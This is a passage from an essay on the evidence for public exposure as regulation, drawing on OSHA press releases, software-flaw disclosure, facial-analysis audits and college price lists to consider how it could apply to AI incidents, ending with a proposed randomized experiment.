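The best-designed study of exposure, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020), concerns factories and building sites. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in much of the United States, adopted a common rule for issuing press releases that named employers. The rule applied when an inspection led to fines above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so Johnson could compare what happened after fines just above and just below the cutoff.

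Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, because OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. Its offices didn't follow the rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces near an employer just above the cutoff. If the press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one press release was

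0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Violations dropped 73% from an average of 2.3. The margin of error in Johnson's online appendix is wide, and the data fit anything from 0.4 fewer violations to no violations at all. The effect showed no clear sign of fading over three years.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In Johnson (2017), an earlier version of the study, the figure was "at least 40", although the estimated effect on violations was almost the same. The number evidently depends a lot on how it is calculated.

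Whether the named employers themselves improved is less certain. They had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections, but complaints and accidents had triggered some of those inspections. Excluding those reduced the difference to 0.6, which could easily have been chance. If AI companies behave similarly, much of the benefit of a public report about one developer may come from improvements at its competitors.

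The press releases also had no measurable effect where unions were weak. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety because they feared how their workers would react. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that after a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry, which led to more inspections and fewer injuries. The finding about unions is a reason for caution about AI, since AI companies have hardly any, though their staff may have other ways to apply pressure. In the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson mentions workers at Google and Starbucks who publicised bad practices on social media.

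### Publishing software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw can publish it or tell only the company that makes the software. Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated that publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The evidence is less clear than that figure suggests. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalyses data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had shared. In the raw data, companies took longer to patch the public flaws than the private ones. The post plausibly suggests that this is because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches took about 35% longer when the flaw was private.

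But the blog's conclusion appears to rest on a misreading of its own statistics. Its model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive number for private disclosure means faster patches. By its published figures, companies patched privately disclosed flaws of average severity at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002, and 0.7 times in 2003. The model also explained little of the variation in patch times. A rough reanalysis doesn't overturn the original study, but it shows that the answer can depend heavily on the year and on how the analyst deals with severity.

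Exposure can also do harm. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. The study found that publishing working attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and did not give companies a sense of urgency about fixing the problem. Someone exposing an AI system can often avoid this danger, for instance by withholding the prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards when reporting that it gives instructions for making a weapon.

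### What makes exposure work

The facial-analysis audits, the safety press releases and the reports of software flaws each concerned a specific defect that somebody could recheck, and it was clear who had to fix it. The company also faced a comparison or a deadline, such as a rival's score or the date of the next test. Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their procedure from software security, where researchers often give a company private notice and time to respond before they publish. They also named several companies at once, which gave each a reason to worry about falling behind.

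Most news stories about AI incidents offer much less. If a newspaper reports the wrong dose in the online pharmacy case, the pharmacy knows it has a problem, but readers can't tell what would count as a repair. A consumer group could instead ask five pharmacies' chatbots the same 200 questions about brand-name drugs, publish the number of dangerous answers from each, and promise to repeat the test in six months. The pharmacy would then have a target, and everyone could see whether the pharmacy had met it.

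Even so, exposing a clear target doesn't always lead to a fix. In 2011 the US Department of Education began publishing lists of the colleges whose prices had risen most. The lists identified a measurable problem, named the colleges responsible and compared them with others. Baker, in *Name and Shame*, compared colleges on either side of the cutoff for the lists and found no consistent effect on affordability or enrolment.

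One likely explanation for the different results is money. A college that cuts its fees loses income, whereas the facial-analysis companies ended up with a better product, since their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. If so, exposure should work best on malfunctions and neglected risks that are cheap to fix, and worst on deliberate deployment choices that make money, like the pharmacy managers' decision to switch off the filter. None of the studies tested this directly.

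### Repairs confined to the test

A company that wants to end bad publicity only has to fix what the critics measured. *Saving Face* also tested age guessing in October 2019, for which nobody had publicly audited Microsoft or Amazon. For both companies, the gap between the best and worst groups was about 29 points for age, compared with half a point or less for gender.

Age is harder to guess than gender. Even with a margin of eight years, Microsoft's software was right only 74% of the time and Amazon's 58%. No earlier test covered age, so both companies may have made some progress. But if they had found the general reason their software did badly on darker-skinned women, they would presumably have looked for the same weakness in their other products.

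Workplaces near a publicised employer made broader improvements. Johnson divided their later violations into those of rules the named employer had broken and those of all other rules, and both fell by 0.22 per inspection. Perhaps this is because a factory manager can't be sure what the next inspector will check, while an AI developer knows which test the newspapers reported. Auditors could create the same uncertainty for developers by keeping some of their questions secret and changing them each time.

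Auditors could also examine how a company works. *Saving Face* cites studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia in which auditors checked companies' internal practices as well as the accounts they submitted, and the companies paid more of their taxes afterwards. Such an audit of the pharmacy could find the dead queue, which a test of the chatbot would miss.

Sometimes exposure leads a company to withdraw a system. Twitter used software to crop photographs in people's timelines. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that the software favoured white faces, and that Twitter then stopped using it for most image previews. A feature like that is easy to give up because users can see the whole picture instead.

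In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until there was a federal law regulating it. These decisions went much further than correcting error rates. They came during mass protests against racism, two years after the first audit, so the audit may have contributed to them but probably wasn't the only cause.

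### Naming a company and alleging foreseeability

A report can name the company whose system caused a harm without alleging that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that the company knew or should have known it could happen. The facial-analysis audits did this when they listed error rates beside companies' names.

None of these studies tested whether alleging that a problem was foreseeable adds to the effect of public exposure. Raji and Buolamwini compared companies named in the first audit with other companies, Arora and colleagues compared publicly disclosed flaws with those kept private, and Baker compared colleges on the lists with colleges that narrowly missed them. Richards, Benn and Zilka mention that foreseeability affects what counts as an adequate response, but they didn't classify incidents by it.

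Johnson came closest to testing whether publicity has a different effect when the violation is willful. OSHA calls a violation "willful" if the employer intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety, which overlaps with both deliberate choice and serious neglect. Johnson found that willful and repeat violations, counted together, became rarer near publicised employers. But he used this category only to measure the result, and didn't compare press releases that alleged willful violations with those that didn't.

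The press releases may also have blamed the employers they named. One from 2009, about a poultry plant in Georgia, began by suggesting that the plant wasn't committed to protecting its workers. Johnson's estimates can't show whether neighbouring managers were reacting to the list of violations, the fine or the accusation.

An allegation that a company should have foreseen an incident might pressure it to fix the problem, because customers would have more reason to expect the company to repeat the mistake. But it might also lead the company to dispute the accusation before fixing anything. A company accused of ignoring a warning may fear that a quick repair will look like a confession, whereas one listed in a table of error rates can improve its product without admitting fault. American federal courts, however, generally don't allow a later repair to be used as proof of negligence.

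Researchers could find out with an experiment. Perez-Truglia and Troiano, in *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, sent letters to 34,334 people who owed taxes in three US states. They randomly varied whether the letters emphasised financial penalties, public shaming or comparisons with other people, and then recorded who paid. A similar study of AI could work like this:

1. Researchers test many companies' customer chatbots for the same minor defect, one that published research had warned about before any of the chatbots launched.
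2. They send every company with the defect the same evidence and the same suggested repair.
3. They randomly decide whether to publish the company's name and, separately, whether to add a paragraph citing the earlier warnings and saying that the company should have expected the problem.
4. After three months and again after a year, they repeat the test and add related questions that they had not asked before.

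The allegation would be true for every company, so the study would not require false accusations. The added questions would show whether companies had found the underlying cause or only corrected the published answers. The researchers would have to choose a harmless defect, because it would be wrong to keep a dangerous one private for a year.

If 50% of companies fixed the defect without the allegation and 60% with it, the study would need about 770 companies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 180 would be enough if the difference were 20 percentage points. The researchers would also have to keep companies from learning about each other's reports. They could perhaps do this by treating all the companies in an industry alike, but that would require an even larger sample.

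Most of the companies in such a study would be deployers like the pharmacy. Their behaviour might not predict how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave, since those companies have more lawyers and many more journalists watch them.
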